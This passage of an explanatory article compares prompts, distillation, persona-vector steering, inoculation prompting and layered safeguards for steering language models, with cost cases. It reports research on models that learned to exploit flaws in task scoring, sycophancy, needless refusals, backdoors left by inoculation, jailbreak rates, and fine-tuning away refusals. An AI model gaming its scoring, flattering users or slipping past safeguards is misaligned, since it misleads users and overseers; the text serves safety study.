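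|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The distilled models did better than the prompted models in every row, possibly because only the distilled models were trained on questions from the same datasets as the test questions. The safety task used collections of hateful and offensive text, so it tested whether a model could classify such text, not whether it would refuse a harmful request.

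Training used 50 steps of 128 questions each and needed no human preference pairs. If distillation took one person a month, at the \$20,000 assumed earlier, the 810-token prompt would become more expensive than distillation after about 12 million queries. A team with a working prompt should therefore estimate the cost of distillation before buying \$500,000 of labels.

Distillation suits rules that rarely change, because each new context needs another training run (*Encode Once, Answer Many*, 2026). That would be impractical for instructions that differ by customer. The student model can also copy the prompt's side effects, including needless refusals.

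*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that a distilled model can perform worse when the old prompt is added back. A team that wants to keep the prompt as a backup should test the distilled model with and without it.

### Training on the best of N answers

Distillation can also remove the running cost of best-of-N sampling, which is much higher than the running cost of a prompt. Sampling 16 answers of 324 tokens each adds 15 answers to every query. At \$8 per million output tokens, the extra answers would cost about \$39,000 per million queries, before scoring.

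In best-of-N distillation, developers generate N answers to each training prompt and rank them with a reward model. They then train the language model to produce an answer like the top-ranked one in a single attempt. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) describes a simple version that fine-tunes on the top-ranked answers and a fuller version that also uses the worst answers.

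*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) instead trains the model to match the probabilities that best-of-N sampling would produce. In its experiments on summarisation and controlled text generation, best-of-N itself worked best. The model trained this way came closest to it, ahead of models trained with the standard RLHF objective. If the model imitates best-of-N well enough, the compute needed to generate answers falls by a factor of N.

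One round can only match best-of-N from the starting model, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes, but repeating it can go further. Suppose a share $u$ of the original answers score below some level. The chance that the best of four scores below it is $u^4$. If the new model learns this perfectly, taking the best of four from the new model gives:

$$(u^4)^4 = u^{16}$$

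Two rounds with four drafts each would therefore match one round with 16, though real training is imperfect, so the gains won't multiply this neatly. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses an iterative version of this idea, with a starting point that moves during training.

Best-of-N distillation still needs a trained reward model, and Sessa and colleagues call their method an RLHF algorithm. Distillation builds the reward model's mistakes into the language model's weights. If best-of-N sampling starts to favour flattering answers, a team can switch it off, but after distillation the team would have to restore an older model or train again.

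### Using steering to improve training

Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are activation directions for character traits, such as sycophancy. Lambert explains that an automatic process can find the direction from a written description of the trait, using the same difference of averages as other steering methods.

Developers can use persona vectors to screen data before training. They measure how far each example moves the model's activations towards an unwanted trait, then review or remove the examples that move them furthest. They can also use the vectors to monitor the trait as the model changes.

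Preventative steering uses the vector to add the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Suppose the training examples show sycophancy at a level of 5 on some internal scale, while the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to make up the difference of 4. If the developer adds a vector worth 4 during training, the weights need little change to match that level. Removing the vector afterwards should return the model to about 1.

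In practice, the protection is partial. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, these models scored 89% to 100% for the trait they had learned. The table shows the trait scores with the strongest steering tested, and how steering changed the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench.

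| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful requests that succeeded after hallucination training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination therefore improved refusals much more than it reduced hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the steering may have mostly counteracted damage from the training examples, since the models trained on sycophancy were much safer to begin with.

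Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects on safety. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. On Qwen2.5 14B, compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points in any series of tests, so a team that checked only MMLU would have missed these changes. Each result came from a single run.

A prompt can play a similar role during training. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model to show the unwanted behaviour while it trains, and removes the instruction afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier report on the use of this technique in production reinforcement learning, where models had learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. Inoculation prompting reduced the resulting broader misconduct by 75–90%.

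Riché and colleagues ran experiments in nine training set-ups. Inoculation prompting sometimes left a backdoor, meaning that prompts resembling the removed instruction could bring back the unwanted behaviour. It also worked poorly when the starting model couldn't produce the behaviour on request or refused to. Preventative steering worked in two of the three set-ups designed to test that problem. The researchers' alternative, which replaces the prompt with a small trained add-on, worked in all three.

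### Who can remove a safeguard

| Safeguard | Does it travel with copied weights? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, runtime steering or decoding method | No | Whoever runs the model |
| Separate filter | No | Whoever runs the service |
| Trained behaviour or weight edit | Yes | Anyone able to change the weights |

A developer that publishes open weights can recommend a safety prompt, but anyone who downloads the model can leave it out. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, though someone with full access can still fine-tune them away, which *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) describes as a known property of open models.

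Safeguards can also weaken when nobody intends to remove them. Glass and colleagues built a steering direction for brevity into the weights of five models. When the models were asked for a brief answer, this edit cut their average response from 108 tokens to 61. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for other purposes. On average, 73% of the reduction survived supervised fine-tuning, and all of it survived RLHF. The two kinds of training used different data, so the results don't show that RLHF preserves such edits better.

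Individual models also varied widely around the average for supervised fine-tuning. Three kept the whole effect, one kept 29% and one lost it completely. The edit remained almost intact in the weights even where the behaviour had changed back, so developers can't confirm that a safeguard still works by inspecting the weights. They have to repeat the behavioural tests after any further training.

Customers of a closed model can't copy its weights or remove the provider's training, although they may get around that training with a jailbreak. They also may not receive every safeguard the provider uses in its own products. For example, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is a published system prompt for the company's chat apps, but a firm that calls the same model through an API writes its own.

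### How large developers combine them

Large developers train their models and then add runtime protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection against misuse of its Astra model for cyberattacks: trained refusals, classifiers that check activity while the model runs, and later analysis to detect and disrupt attackers. OpenAI sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. Other classifiers monitor the model's reasoning and actions and can stop unauthorised activity.

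OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training made a large difference, but 8.5% of the requests still got past the model. If a classifier caught 90% of those, less than 1% of all requests would get past both. The actual share could be higher, because a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the classifier.

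OpenAI calls alignment training "one layer of safety" but says its monitoring can't replace good alignment. Most runtime layers of this kind rely on trained classifiers, so they add to the cost of RLHF, but they also protect against its failures.

### Three cases

An insurer uses a closed model to answer 2 million customer questions a year, and some answers misstate policy terms. It should start with a prompt that supplies the relevant policy text and tells the model to answer only from it. An extra 810 tokens per question would cost \$3,240 a year, and even ten times as many tokens would cost far less than a labelling contract. The insurer should also write its own safety instructions. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic found that Opus 5 was consistently safer with the chat app's system prompt than without it, and advises developers to add similar protection.

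The insurer should try another method if the model still gives too many wrong answers in tests with the prompt. It could pay for fine-tuning, if the provider offers it, or send difficult questions to staff. Savings alone would not justify a \$500,000 training project unless traffic grew about 150-fold.

A university laboratory with 500 labelled comparisons and an open chat model with 8 billion weights wants to publish a tutoring model that doesn't insult students. It should write a prompt, keep most of its labels for testing, and use context distillation if the prompt works. The published weights will then include the improvement, and the laboratory won't need to buy more labels.

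If no prompt produces good answers, the laboratory has nothing useful to distil. It could then try a weight edit such as ProFS, which needs few examples, or use AI feedback to label more pairs for DPO. If it decides to run the tutor on its own servers and change the rules every term, it should keep the prompt and skip distillation.

A developer has 300 million users who each ask five questions a day, and its assistant too often agrees with their false beliefs. It should train the model on targeted data that includes both users who are right and users who are wrong. At the assumed prices, an 810-token prompt would cost about \$2.4 million a day and pass the \$500,000 break-even point in roughly five hours, or two days with caching. A developer that runs its own computers would pay less, but at this scale training would still soon be cheaper.

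The developer should still use a prompt or filter if the fault needs fixing today, or if the rules differ between countries. If tests show that the trained version now contradicts users who are right, the developer should hold it back and use a temporary prompt on the old model, even if that costs \$2.4 million a day.
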